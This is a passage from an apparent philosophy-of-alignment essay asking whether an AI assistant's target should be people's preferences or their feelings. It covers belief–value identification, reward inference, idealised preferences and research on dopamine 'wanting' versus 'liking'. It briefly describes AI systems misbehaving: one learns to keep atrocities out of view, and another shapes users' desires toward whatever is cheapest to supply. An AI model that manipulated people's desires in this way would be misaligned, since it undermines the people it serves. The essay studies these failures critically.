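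That system requires people to compare options across different beliefs, such as losing an umbrella when they think rain is likely with losing €5 when they think it is unlikely. Nobody faces such a choice, because people choose with the beliefs they have. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond choices in a similar way. If so, a strict behaviourist, who takes a preference to be only a pattern of choices, cannot say which of two people minds the rain more if they always make the same choices.

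### Experiments that separate beliefs from values

Other economists have tried to stay closer to ordinary choices. In Drèze's example, a sailor may meet a storm that could break the mast, and can take on extra crew to make a broken mast less likely. We then look for a change in payments that the sailor values equally with and without the crew. Since the crew alters the chance of a broken mast, the change must be worth as much to the sailor with the mast broken as with it intact, which gives us a common scale for the two cases. The method assumes that once the voyage is over, having had a crew makes no difference to what money is worth. Drèze expects the full conditions for identification to fail in many situations, perhaps most.

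Even when people can't influence an event, such as rain, new information about it can help separate what they want from what they believe, if we know in advance how likely that information is. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) builds a method on this. In its example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. If it is worth nine times as much when they can enjoy it together, she thinks he has a 50% chance. To find out which, Tsakas imagines entering the husband in a drug trial, with an even chance of a placebo, and letting her bet on which treatment he received.

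Emil and Dana could make similar bets about a weather app. Suppose it forecasts rain, and we tell Dana that there is a 50% chance that the app is broken and its forecast is noise. If it is broken, she still thinks rain is 20% likely, and if it works, she thinks rain is 60% likely. We now offer her two bets on whether the app works, one that counts only if it rains and one that counts only if it stays dry. Within each bet the weather is fixed, so a euro is worth the same whether she wins or loses. Her choices will show that she thinks the app has a 75% chance of working if it rains and a 33% chance if it stays dry. If r is her overall probability of rain, then

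0.75r + 0.33(1 − r) = 0.5

which gives r = 0.4. Since she thinks there is a 25% chance that the app is broken if it rains, her probability of rain given a broken app is 0.25 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.2. This is what she believed before she saw the forecast. Emil's bets would lead to 40% in the same way.

This works where ordinary evidence failed because we have fixed the chance that the app is broken. It also requires Dana to accept that figure, update by Bayes' rule and not care whether the app works once she knows the weather. Tsakas acknowledges that choices cannot test this last assumption. But it is much easier to believe than Savage's, because we can choose an app she has no stake in but have no control over whether she cares about rain. So for a rational person, separating beliefs from values is easier than separating wants from mistakes in planning, which remained impossible even with every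 experiment allowed. But an assistant has to set up such experiments or ask questions rather than merely watch.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually rely on assumptions to separate those rewards from beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey economists' and computer scientists' methods for inferring rewards in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and explain that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both a person's rewards and their beliefs about what will follow from each action. With two situations and two actions, for example, behaviour provides only two numbers, the chance of taking the first action in each situation. Describing the rewards takes four numbers, and describing the beliefs takes another four.

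A common solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. Suppose an assistant knew that the true chance of rain was 15% and assumed that Dana and Emil knew it too. If each valued an umbrella at 2, the assistant would infer that getting wet would be a loss of 2/0.15, or about 13, for each of them, and it would pack two umbrellas. Under this assumption, the assistant mistakes every false belief for an unusual taste and acts to satisfy that taste.

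Researchers can also infer what people believe when they know what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game. With some further restrictions, they could recover what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. Few everyday activities have such a clear aim.

Observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant, but only if the observer knows what the person believes in both. With only one environment, the rewards remain uncertain even if the observer knows the person's beliefs. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes a standard remedy of assuming the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation. For instance, a study of people who read serialised fiction sets the value of giving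 up a story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions when circumstances change.

These assumptions can be good enough in practice. Google Maps developers inferred what drivers want from 110 million trips, and the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24% on the developers' measure of quality. Drivers usually have a fair idea of how long a familiar road takes, so treating their beliefs as accurate probably does little harm. The assumption is riskier when people are choosing a pension or a medical treatment.

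Recent machine-learning papers treat beliefs more explicitly, but they still need such assumptions. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents, first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour and then infers rewards given those beliefs. It leaves inferring the two jointly to future work. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies how errors in estimated beliefs affect the rewards learned from comparisons, assuming that reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the umbrella example, an assistant that thought Emil put the chance of rain at 20% instead of 40% would double its estimate of his loss from getting wet.

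Inferred beliefs are also hard to check. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that looks for beliefs that would plausibly explain a person's actions given what they have seen, and notes that realistic settings often provide no record of the true beliefs for comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) more cautiously accepts that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, and works out which actions remain possible given that uncertainty. An assistant could do the same with Emil and ask him about the umbrella whenever the possible answers differ.

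### Caring about things nobody observes

Dana and Emil will find out whether it rained, but in *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that much of what people value can't be observed this way. Our eyes and ears receive only light and sound, from which we infer that there are trees, cars and other people. Our values mostly concern these inferred things. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy wants the stranger's smile to be real, though a forced smile may look exactly the same. People also care whether strangers they will never meet are happy, even though they will never find out.

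When people care about something they cannot observe, their choices can depend only on their estimate of it. If Dana cannot tell a real smile from a forced one, she will respond to both the same way, however much the difference matters to her. And if nothing she does affects a stranger in another country, we cannot learn from her choices how much she cares about that stranger. This would be true even if she were perfectly rational and we knew all her beliefs.

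In Wentworth's example of how an AI system could go wrong, the system has people rank possible worlds from pictures. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. People rank such a world low when they see pictures of mass graves, but often they see no sign of the killings and rank it as highly as a peaceful one. The system infers that people want genocides to stay out of the news. It could have people rank its actions instead, but they would then have to predict the results, and some actions might involve things they have no concept of, just as people centuries ago had no concept of genetic engineering.

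The obvious correction is to satisfy what people value in reality, not just in their estimates. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what in the world, if anything, a person's concepts refer to. This seems manageable for trees, since even an alien would notice that they have much in common. But a person may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be at peace. An assistant that adopts this person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, but its own picture contains no ghosts for the wish to refer to.

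Feelings are a more important case than ghosts, because they exist and people care about them a great deal. Suppose Fiona's father has advanced dementia and can no longer say how he feels. She asks an assistant to choose between two care homes, and she most wants him to be comfortable. He would smile more in the first home, because the staff give residents a sedative that relaxes the face, but he would feel better in the second. Fiona would choose the first home from a video, but only the second would satisfy her preference, which is for him to feel well.

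The assistant can know exactly what Fiona wants and still not know whether she has got it. To find out, it has to judge how her father feels, which is the same hidden variable that an assistant with a hedonic target would have to estimate. Such preferences are common. Parents want their children to be happy, and many people who buy eggs want the hens not to suffer. A preference target therefore does not avoid the problem of other minds, because whether these preferences are satisfied depends on how others feel.

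Taking Fiona's preference to be about signs of comfort would avoid this, but then a drug that only made her father smile would satisfy it, and so would a convincing fake video. She would reject both if she knew about them. A functionalist might reply that she wants his brain to be in a state that plays a certain role, which scientists could study like any other mechanism. That may be right, but if feelings are states of this kind, a hedonic target also becomes easier to observe.

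### Using the helper's best estimate

A more promising reply is that the assistant does not need certainty. It can make its own estimate of how Fiona's father would feel in each home and combine that estimate with what Fiona values. Drèze mentions a similar idea from medicine, that decisions should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's values. The assistant would do the same with the umbrellas, using its own 15% estimate of the chance of rain and each person's loss from getting wet.

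This rule is sensible, since it stops the assistant from aiming at what merely looks good to Fiona. But applying it requires first separating the patient's values from their beliefs. A patient who refuses an operation may dread surgery or overestimate its risks, and the doctor has to know which before substituting better probabilities.

The estimates also differ in how far anyone can check them. If the assistant gives a 15% chance of rain on a hundred mornings, it should rain on about fifteen of them, so anyone who records the weather can tell whether its forecasts are reliable. There is no such record of what Fiona's father feels. The assistant can compare its estimate with his heart rate, nurses' ratings or what people in earlier stages of dementia say, but each comparison assumes something about how these signs relate to feelings. Usually the signs agree and the assumption is uncontroversial.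 For example, if he winces whenever a nurse moves his left arm, people can conclude that it hurts without a theory of consciousness.

The assumption matters more when the signs are unfamiliar or disagree. Suppose someone tells an assistant to order dinner and to avoid anything that suffered. Whether it may order shrimp depends almost entirely on whether shrimp feel pain, which no fact about that person can settle. The assistant can estimate a probability, but only by relying on an uncertain linking law about which nervous systems produce feelings. An assistant with a hedonic target could use the same estimate. The reply therefore shows how to act on a preference that depends on hidden feelings, but it gives preference targets no advantage in such cases.

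The advantage may remain in other cases. If Emil wants a dry coat or a house with a garden, the assistant can check whether he has it without asking how anyone feels. What people want therefore partly determines how much of a preference target depends on feelings, and this will vary from person to person. If someone mainly wants their children to be happy, most of the target depends on feelings.

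## Correcting preferences for ignorance and error

An assistant that uses its own estimate of the chance of rain no longer takes people's choices at face value. Most philosophers who define a person's good by what the person wants go further and correct the wants too. Bernard Williams gave a standard example in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He wants to mix the contents with tonic and drink the result, but Williams denies that he has a reason to. Someone who handed him the glass would not be helping him.

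In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences are those shown in behaviour, including any based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Philosophers call preferences corrected in this way idealised preferences. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) names nine well-known defenders of accounts based on them, including Harsanyi.

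Williams's drinker wants gin, and someone who knows about the petrol can satisfy that want, without improving it, by fetching another bottle. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith suspects that idealisation owes some of its appeal to cases like this, where the only error is about the means to a fixed end. Only one of the eight cases he lists, in which people seem to be wrong about what to value, clearly fits this pattern. In that case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. In another, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. More facts about the colleague need not settle whether Harriet's desire or her wish to be rid of it should count. Correcting her means choosing between them, which requires a normative assumption.

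Harsanyi's definition combines both kinds of correction. An experimenter can give people facts or time to think and see what they choose. But no experiment shows which state of mind is most conducive to rational choice, and Ana might give one answer in the evening and another at six in the morning.

### Four ways to idealise

The simplest procedure is to ask what a person would want if they were fully informed. Its defenders disagree about what being fully informed requires. According to Sobel, Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required perfectly accurate powers of imagination. The procedure also gives odd results, because knowledge changes what is worth wanting. For example, a fully informed person would have no use for a map and no interest in a detective novel.

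Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this by treating the informed self as an adviser. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) states that, on this view, something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who craves milk, which would make him feel worse because he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

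No experimenter could observe what a fully informed adviser would recommend, because no human being could hold that much information. Carlsmith imagines that his fully informed self would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" prefers a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something he cannot explain, to a world of happy puppies. Carlsmith does not know how to decide whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or has become an alien. Shemmer argues that an adviser could reasonably want me to have only the desires it could support with information it could reliably convey to me. This limits the advice to what a human could understand, but an observer would still have to guess how the conversation would go.

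In reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, a person starts from judgements they already make and adjusts their general principles and their opinions about particular cases until the two fit together. In one of Carlsmith's cases, Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. He can become consistent by giving up any one of these beliefs. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would give up the third, but someone who cared more about simple principles might give up the second. The method has no rule for weighing simplicity against intuition, so an observer who knew all of Giovanni's opinions would still have to choose a version of the method.

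In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed that an AI system act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The system would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. Its designers would not have to list the values it should follow, but the system would have to work out how billions of people would develop over a shared history that never takes place.

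Yudkowsky's proposal also lets people's wishes shape the procedure, since it refers to the people they wish they were. Carlsmith points out that people may be as torn about who they wish they were as about everything else. Asking which procedure they would choose after idealisation is circular, like telling a group divided over voting systems to decide by using the best one. It is also not enough for the person a procedure produces to approve of it, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

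### The same facts in a different order

After choosing a procedure, designers must also decide the order in which the imagined person learns things. Suppose Greta has €20,000 to give away and can either buy mosquito nets for strangers or rescue her sister's bakery. Let w be the weight she gives to the strangers, from 0 if only her sister counts to 1 if only the strangers do. w starts at 0.5, and she will buy the nets if it ends up higher.

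She has two accurate documents to read. A medical report on malaria supports position 1, and her sister's diary from the bakery's worst year supports position 0. Each time she reads one, she moves halfway towards the position it supports. But if that position is more than 0.5 away from her own, the document seems one-sided to her and she does not move.

If Greta reads the report first, she moves to 0.75. The diary is now 0.75 away, so it has no effect. Rereading the report takes her to 0.875, rereading the diary still changes nothing, and she buys the nets. If she reads the diary first, she moves to 0.25, the report has no effect, and she saves the bakery. Either way, she has read everything and her preference is settled.

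A defender of idealisation might call Greta's resistance a bias and remove it, so that she always moves halfway, but the order in which she reads the documents would still matter. Reading the report and then the diary takes her to 0.375, and the reverse takes her to 0.625. If she keeps alternating between them, she ends up moving between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on which she read last. A rule that gave the documents equal weight in any order would leave her at 0.5, with no preference.

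Beliefs do not have this problem in theory, because Bayes' rule gives the same result in whatever order the evidence arrives. There is no comparable rule for how facts should change what a person wants for its own sake.

Greta's numbers are invented, but values do seem to develop this way. Carlsmith describes someone who, after meeting a woman who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this may see reading the novel as brainwashing beforehand, but would see it as an education afterwards.

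Researchers could measure how common such effects are by giving the same documents to two groups in different orders. They could not test both orders on Greta, because she can read the diary for the first time only once. With a complete model of her brain, they could simulate both orders and learn that she buys the nets in one and saves the bakery in the other, but they would still have to decide which result is her idealised preference.

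Different idealisation procedures may produce results with much in common. Carlsmith thinks that few of his possible idealised selves would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as possible, and that it may be right to defer to them where most of them agree. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, accepts that different procedures may produce significantly different preferences, but thinks that if idealisation makes sense at all, picking a plausible procedure is better than giving up on it. This is sensible, but anyone who does it is partly choosing what the person's preferences are, and can't claim that the person's behaviour revealed them.

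### Knowing what each life would be like

Sobel argues that an adviser who compares a person's possible lives must know what each would be like to live. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart even though they are incompatible and the marriage would make her unhappy. Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she desires the marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would have.

Several philosophers, including Sobel himself, objected to this requirement because they doubted that anyone could meet it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the approach unworkable. One of his examples is a person's possible first kisses. The adviser would have to experience each of them as someone who had never kissed anyone, which is impossible after the first. We could erase the adviser's memory after each kiss and restore all the memories at the end, but the adviser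 would then have to reconcile the judgments of many different selves.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no single point of view lets someone appreciate every life a person might lead. For example, a nun's life looks different to someone with faith than to someone without it, and an adviser cannot be both. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati also held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and it is doubtful that the wishes of someone so transformed by knowledge would. She added that people have ideals about what kind of person to be, which may conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that these ideals are themselves part of a person's motives, so an adviser can take them into account.

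David Velleman raised a different difficulty in 1988. A fact may affect people differently depending on whether they encounter it in words, in pictures or as part of a story, and there is no uniquely correct way to present it. Greta might react quite differently to a table of malaria deaths than to a photograph of one child, although both are accurate.

A defender can reply that the adviser doesn't have to be perfect. People choose between ice creams, jobs and cities with only a rough idea of what each would be like, and nobody concludes that they have no informed preferences. This reply seems right about the first kisses, but the adviser must still know something about experience. For the comparison with a hedonic target, that requirement matters more than whether the adviser's knowledge could ever be complete.

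Suppose Ana has never trained for a marathon and asks her assistant whether she should. Her idealised preference is the one she would have if she knew how the cold mornings, the boredom and the finish would feel. To work out this preference, the assistant apparently has to estimate how these things would feel to her, just as it would with a hedonic target.

The assistant could try to predict Ana's preference without estimating her feelings. It might find people like her who have trained for a marathon and have spent a year without training, and ask which they preferred. John Stuart Mill proposed a test of this kind, in which people who know two pleasures judge between them. The assistant would need only a record of what experienced people chose, not a linking law from brain states to feelings.

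But the assistant would need to know whether those people remembered their experience accurately. A runner may recall a marathon as glorious when most of it was miserable, and her wish to run another then rests on a false belief, like the wish to marry the sweetheart. To tell her apart from a runner with an accurate memory, the assistant has to compare what she remembers with what she felt. It could ask runners how they feel at every mile, but it would then be assuming that their reports match their feelings, as it would with a hedonic target. The two targets still differ when a runner knows exactly how miserable she was and wants to do it again, because under a preference target her wish decides the matter.

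### Why correct preferences at all?

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), asked what entitles people who base value on wants to idealise, or correct, those wants. He compared this to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Similarly, if things are good for Ana because she wants them, it is hard to see why her wants need correcting. Correction would make sense if her wants were evidence of a good independent of them, but philosophers who base value on wants deny that there is one.

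Sobel replies that there is an independent fact for the procedure to get right, namely what the options would be like. Testers who want to know which ice cream someone likes best may clean the person's palate between flavours, change the order and make sure no trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. They do this to give the person an accurate impression of each flavour, and they don't need a prior view about which one the person ought to like. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

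Sobel's reply is convincing for ice cream and for Ana's marathon, but it justifies only some of the corrections that defenders of idealisation want to make. He says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot ensure an accurate forecast. Removing Harriet's sadism gives her no better idea of what her colleague's suffering would be like, and Giovanni's beliefs may be inconsistent even if he pictures every case perfectly. Sobel mentions another justification, that desires formed in light of the facts are more rational, but doubts that most defenders had this in mind. On his preferred account, the best-supported reason for correcting preferences is to bring them into line with what experiences would really be like. A preference target that relies on this reason therefore still depends on experience.

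### The rational agent inside the person

Economists who advise governments face the same problem, because people often choose against what seem to be their own interests. Fanciullo says a common response is to aim at people's latent preferences, the ones they would act on if they were perfectly rational. He doubts that economists could discover these preferences. He also doubts that satisfying them would always help, since what a perfectly rational version of someone prefers might leave the actual person indifferent or even deeply upset.

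Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to stay closer to choices in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They describe a choice by the set of available options, X, and by any circumstances, d, that may affect what a person picks but that a planner considers irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as which option comes first on a form. If C(X, d) is what the person chooses, then x is unambiguously better than y when

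y ∉ C(X, d) for every X that contains both x and y, and every d

This means the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a worker can save 0%, 5% or 10% of their pay. They never choose 0% when they could save something. Between 5% and 10%, they take whichever is already ticked on the form. By this definition, 5% and 10% are both better than 0%, but neither is better than the other.

This method needs no hidden ranking, but the more a person's choices depend on circumstances, the more options it leaves unranked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let planners discard choices that people make under a misunderstanding. For example, Americans in London often look the wrong way before stepping into the road, which isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. But the choice itself doesn't show that the person misunderstood, so the planner needs other evidence to discard it. The planner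 also has to decide which features of a choice belong in d, as circumstances, and which are part of the option. Someone who thought it mattered whether an apple was the last in the bowl would count that as part of the option, as Sen did.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised the search for latent preferences. They argue that economists who correct people's choices picture each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. On this picture, removing the distortions would reveal the agent's consistent preferences. But psychologists have found no such agent, and the economists do not explain how it would form its preferences.

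In their example, a customer in a cafeteria chooses between cake and fruit and takes whichever is at the front of the display. With unlimited powers of reasoning, the customer would make no mistakes about health or cost, but might still feel more like cake when they see it first. If neither choice involves an error, correcting errors will not show which one the customer truly prefers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an observer cannot tell from behaviour which reward function a person has. Infante and colleagues raise a deeper doubt by questioning whether there is always a single one to find. Their argument allows that there sometimes is. The tourists in London, for example, would agree before, during and after their trip that they do not want to be run over. The doubt is most troubling for choices like the cafeteria customer's, where people have no firm view and small details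 determine what they do.

### Making do with actual preferences

A philosopher could avoid these difficulties by leaving preferences uncorrected. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that a theory of welfare can explain, without mentioning idealised desires, why it is sometimes bad to get what we want. His theory counts only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Each basic desire raises a person's welfare by an amount equal to its strength while it is satisfied, and lowers it by the same amount while it is frustrated.

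Suppose someone is thirsty and wants to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Their desire to quench their thirst has a strength of 5, and the desires that illness would frustrate have a total strength of 30. Drinking gives 5 − 30 = −25 and going thirsty gives −5, so it is better not to drink. Satisfying the thirst would be good in itself but bad because of the illness it would cause. The same reasoning explains why Williams's drinker should not drink the petrol.

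Heathwood treats desires that come from advertising similarly. He counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still wants the thing once they have it, and people who buy gadgets from late-night adverts often lose interest when the gadgets arrive. If a buyer is still pleased, Heathwood concludes that the gadget has made them better off, whatever they thought before seeing the advert.

This theory still depends on things that nobody observes, although it needs no galaxy-sized adviser and no rule about the order in which people learn things. The sum compares the desires a person would have in two lives, and the person leads only one of them. An observer also has to know which desires are basic and how strong they are. But much of this uncertainty concerns ordinary facts. For example, doctors have seen many people fall ill from dirty water, and know roughly what such people want to do but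 can't.

Heathwood's view commits him to some unattractive conclusions. A terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and succeeds, is doing well. The same is true of a man, in an example from Rawls, whose only wish is to count blades of grass. To make this easier to accept, Heathwood separates welfare from virtue, dignity and achievement, and points out that a theory of welfare does not imply that anyone ought to help the terrorist. The designers of an AI system cannot rely on that defence alone, because an alignment target is what the system is meant to promote. They would need a further principle to stop the system from helping the terrorist.

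A system that aimed to satisfy people's actual desires could also succeed by changing them. If pleased customers are better off no matter how their desires arose, the system could encourage strong desires for whatever is cheapest to supply, as the smart pantry did by accident. Hardship can change desires too. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept their deprivation and want less than others do. Heathwood, who later narrowed his theory to desires that involve genuine attraction, has a different objection to the 2005 version. He thinks it is probably false because it counts desires about remote matters, such as a wish that a stranger on a train will succeed, even if the person wishing never hears of the stranger again.

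Gabriel considers an AI system that does what a person would want it to do if they were rational and informed. He thinks it could avoid many errors, but its designers would have to pass the preferences they observe through a corrective filter, which makes the approach "no longer strictly empiricist". The filter also wouldn't remove every harmful preference, since people who know all the facts and reason well may still want to hurt themselves or others.

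Some of this filter can be tested empirically. If the assistant predicts that Greta would change her mind on learning that the nets are faulty, it can tell her and see whether she does. It can do the same for many factual errors, and would then be following her actual, better-informed preference instead of a hypothetical one. But the assistant also chooses the order in which it presents information. If Greta will buy the nets after reading the facts in one order and save the bakery after reading them in the other, the assistant cannot justify its choice of order by the preference she ends up with.

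## Deciding whether preferences must be felt to count

Even an assistant that didn't correct Greta's preferences would have to know which of her mental states are preferences. Heathwood's 2005 theory counts whatever a person wants for its own sake. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood argues that this includes too much, because people use "want" for two different states.

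### Pursuing something and being drawn to it

A behavioural desire is a disposition to try to bring something about. Anyone who does something voluntarily wants to do it in this sense. Genuine attraction means finding something appealing, being at least a little enthusiastic about it and tending to picture it with pleasure. Heathwood uses an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who longs for a walk after a morning's work. A depressed acquaintance sends him a note, and his heart sinks, but he goes to keep the man company. Gosling says he didn't want to go. A critic could reply that he must have wanted to, since nobody forced him. Heathwood thinks both are right, because Gosling means genuine attraction and the critic means behavioural desire.

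Heathwood claims that only satisfying genuine attractions makes a person's life go better, and he supports this with four cases. In one, you and a friend have one slice of pizza left. You crave it all evening, but you say you are full, let your friend eat it and never wish you had done otherwise. You got what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, so a theory that counts behavioural desires implies that you acted in your own interest. But you made a sacrifice, and a theory that counts only genuine attractions explains why.

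Compulsive desires are another case. Derek Parfit imagined giving someone a drug that causes neither pleasure nor pain but makes them wake every morning with a powerful desire for more, which they can always satisfy. It seems absurd that this would benefit them. Warren Quinn's Radio Man is similarly disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he has no wish to hear anything. Heathwood concludes that neither the addict nor Radio Man benefits from getting what he pursues. But if the drug did appeal to the addict and had no bad effects, Heathwood would consider it a benefit, like a new hobby.

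The third case is a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month. At every moment he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is not to smoke, yet he has a terrible month. In the last case, Lois overhears museum visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and would pay more to avoid that than for almost anything else. She now has a very strong behavioural desire, which is satisfied at once, but her day is no better for it.

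These cases are persuasive about welfare, but they are a less reliable guide to what an AI system should do. An assistant that served only your attractions would urge you to eat the last slice of pizza after you had decided to give it away. Its designers could want it to respect that decision without believing it was good for you.

Attraction may itself need dividing, because *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* distinguishes being drawn to an outcome from dreading its absence. For example, getting a new computer might raise someone's welfare by 5 and missing out might lower it by 1, while staying free of ants might raise it by 1 and being covered in them might lower it by 5. Success and failure differ by 6 in both cases, so the person might pay the same for the computer as for staying free of ants. An assistant that could create desires and then satisfy them would do five times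 as much good with the first kind, but it could not tell from what people pay which kind it had created.

### Whether attraction has to be conscious

Heathwood says that attraction feels different from behavioural desire, and that the feeling is part of how the person relates to the thing they want. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues more directly that a being without feelings could not have desires. If you want gin rather than vodka for its own sake, you have at least some reason to order gin. Radio Man's disposition to turn on radios gives him no reason to do so, even when doing so has no downside. Smithies infers that the disposition isn't a desire, and that it lacks any tendency to feel drawn to turning radios on.

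On this account, Ana can want to run while she is asleep, provided she is disposed to feel attracted to running when she thinks about it. A critic may reply that Radio Man's state is still a desire, just a pointless one. That would change little here, since Heathwood would be content with the label "genuine attraction theorist" if "desire" turned out to mean something else. He and the critic would still disagree about whether the state that matters involves feeling.

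Some psychologists think that positive and negative reactions can occur without being felt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty people were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than those shown neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither changed how people rated their mood. Joseph LeDoux, who studies fear in the brain, holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that what people say is the best evidence of it. Berridge replies that a definition cannot settle a question of fact. The experiment doesn't establish unconscious attraction, though, because the drinkers may have consciously found the drink appealing without knowing why.

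A study of cocaine users is harder to explain that way. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe how the users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both were worthless and insisted they had tried them equally, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more. On Heathwood's view, they had only a behavioural desire for the drug, since they pursued it without reporting any attraction to it.

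If attraction has to be felt, an assistant with a preference target has to estimate how the prospect of a run feels to Ana, as well as predict what she will do. This differs from estimating how the run itself will feel, since she may look forward to a run that turns out to be miserable. But both are estimates of feelings, so the preference target loses the advantage it was supposed to have in principle.

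### Rats that like sugar but do not seek it

Experiments on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, suggest that there is a real difference between pursuing something and enjoying it. In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Berridge and colleagues tested this by putting tastes directly into rats' mouths and recording their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do.

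The researchers used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. Afterwards the rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar solution entered their mouths. They could also be trained to find the same taste aversive and gape at it, so the reaction was not a fixed reflex. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found the reverse. Electrical stimulation made rats eat at least four times as much as usual without making them react more positively to sweetness.

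Berridge concludes that dopamine drives "wanting" but not "liking", and uses quotation marks because either process may be unconscious. "Liking" seems to depend on "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Opioids injected there can double or triple positive facial reactions.

Rats can even "want" something they have only ever disliked. In one experiment, a lever appeared just before each rat received a mouthful of water three times saltier than the sea, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again.

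The interpretation of the dopamine results is disputed. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that rats given a dopamine-blocking drug lick sugar solution in shorter bursts, as they do when it is diluted, which suggests that they enjoy it less. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* responds that a rat has to approach a drink to lick it, so licking also reflects "wanting", whereas a taste placed in the mouth requires no approach. This is a good reason to prefer the facial measure, though it partly relies on the distinction in dispute.

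Edmund Rolls's theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, gives wanting and liking a common source. Genes or learning specify something as a goal, and this makes an animal both work for it and respond emotionally when it arrives. That would explain why the two usually go together. The theory still allows for separate mechanisms further along, which the findings from rats without dopamine seem to require.

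Studies of people mostly support separating wanting from liking. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward, but not how much they said they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioids. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures more than in symbols of money. It also reduced activity in reward-related brain regions when the pictures appeared, but not while the volunteers waited for them.

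### People who could stimulate their own brains

The psychiatrist Robert Heath and his group at Tulane University let some patients stimulate their own brains. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes a 1963 experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. A lever and a button each activated an electrode, and the researchers varied which electrodes these were and the strength of the current. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, concluded that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

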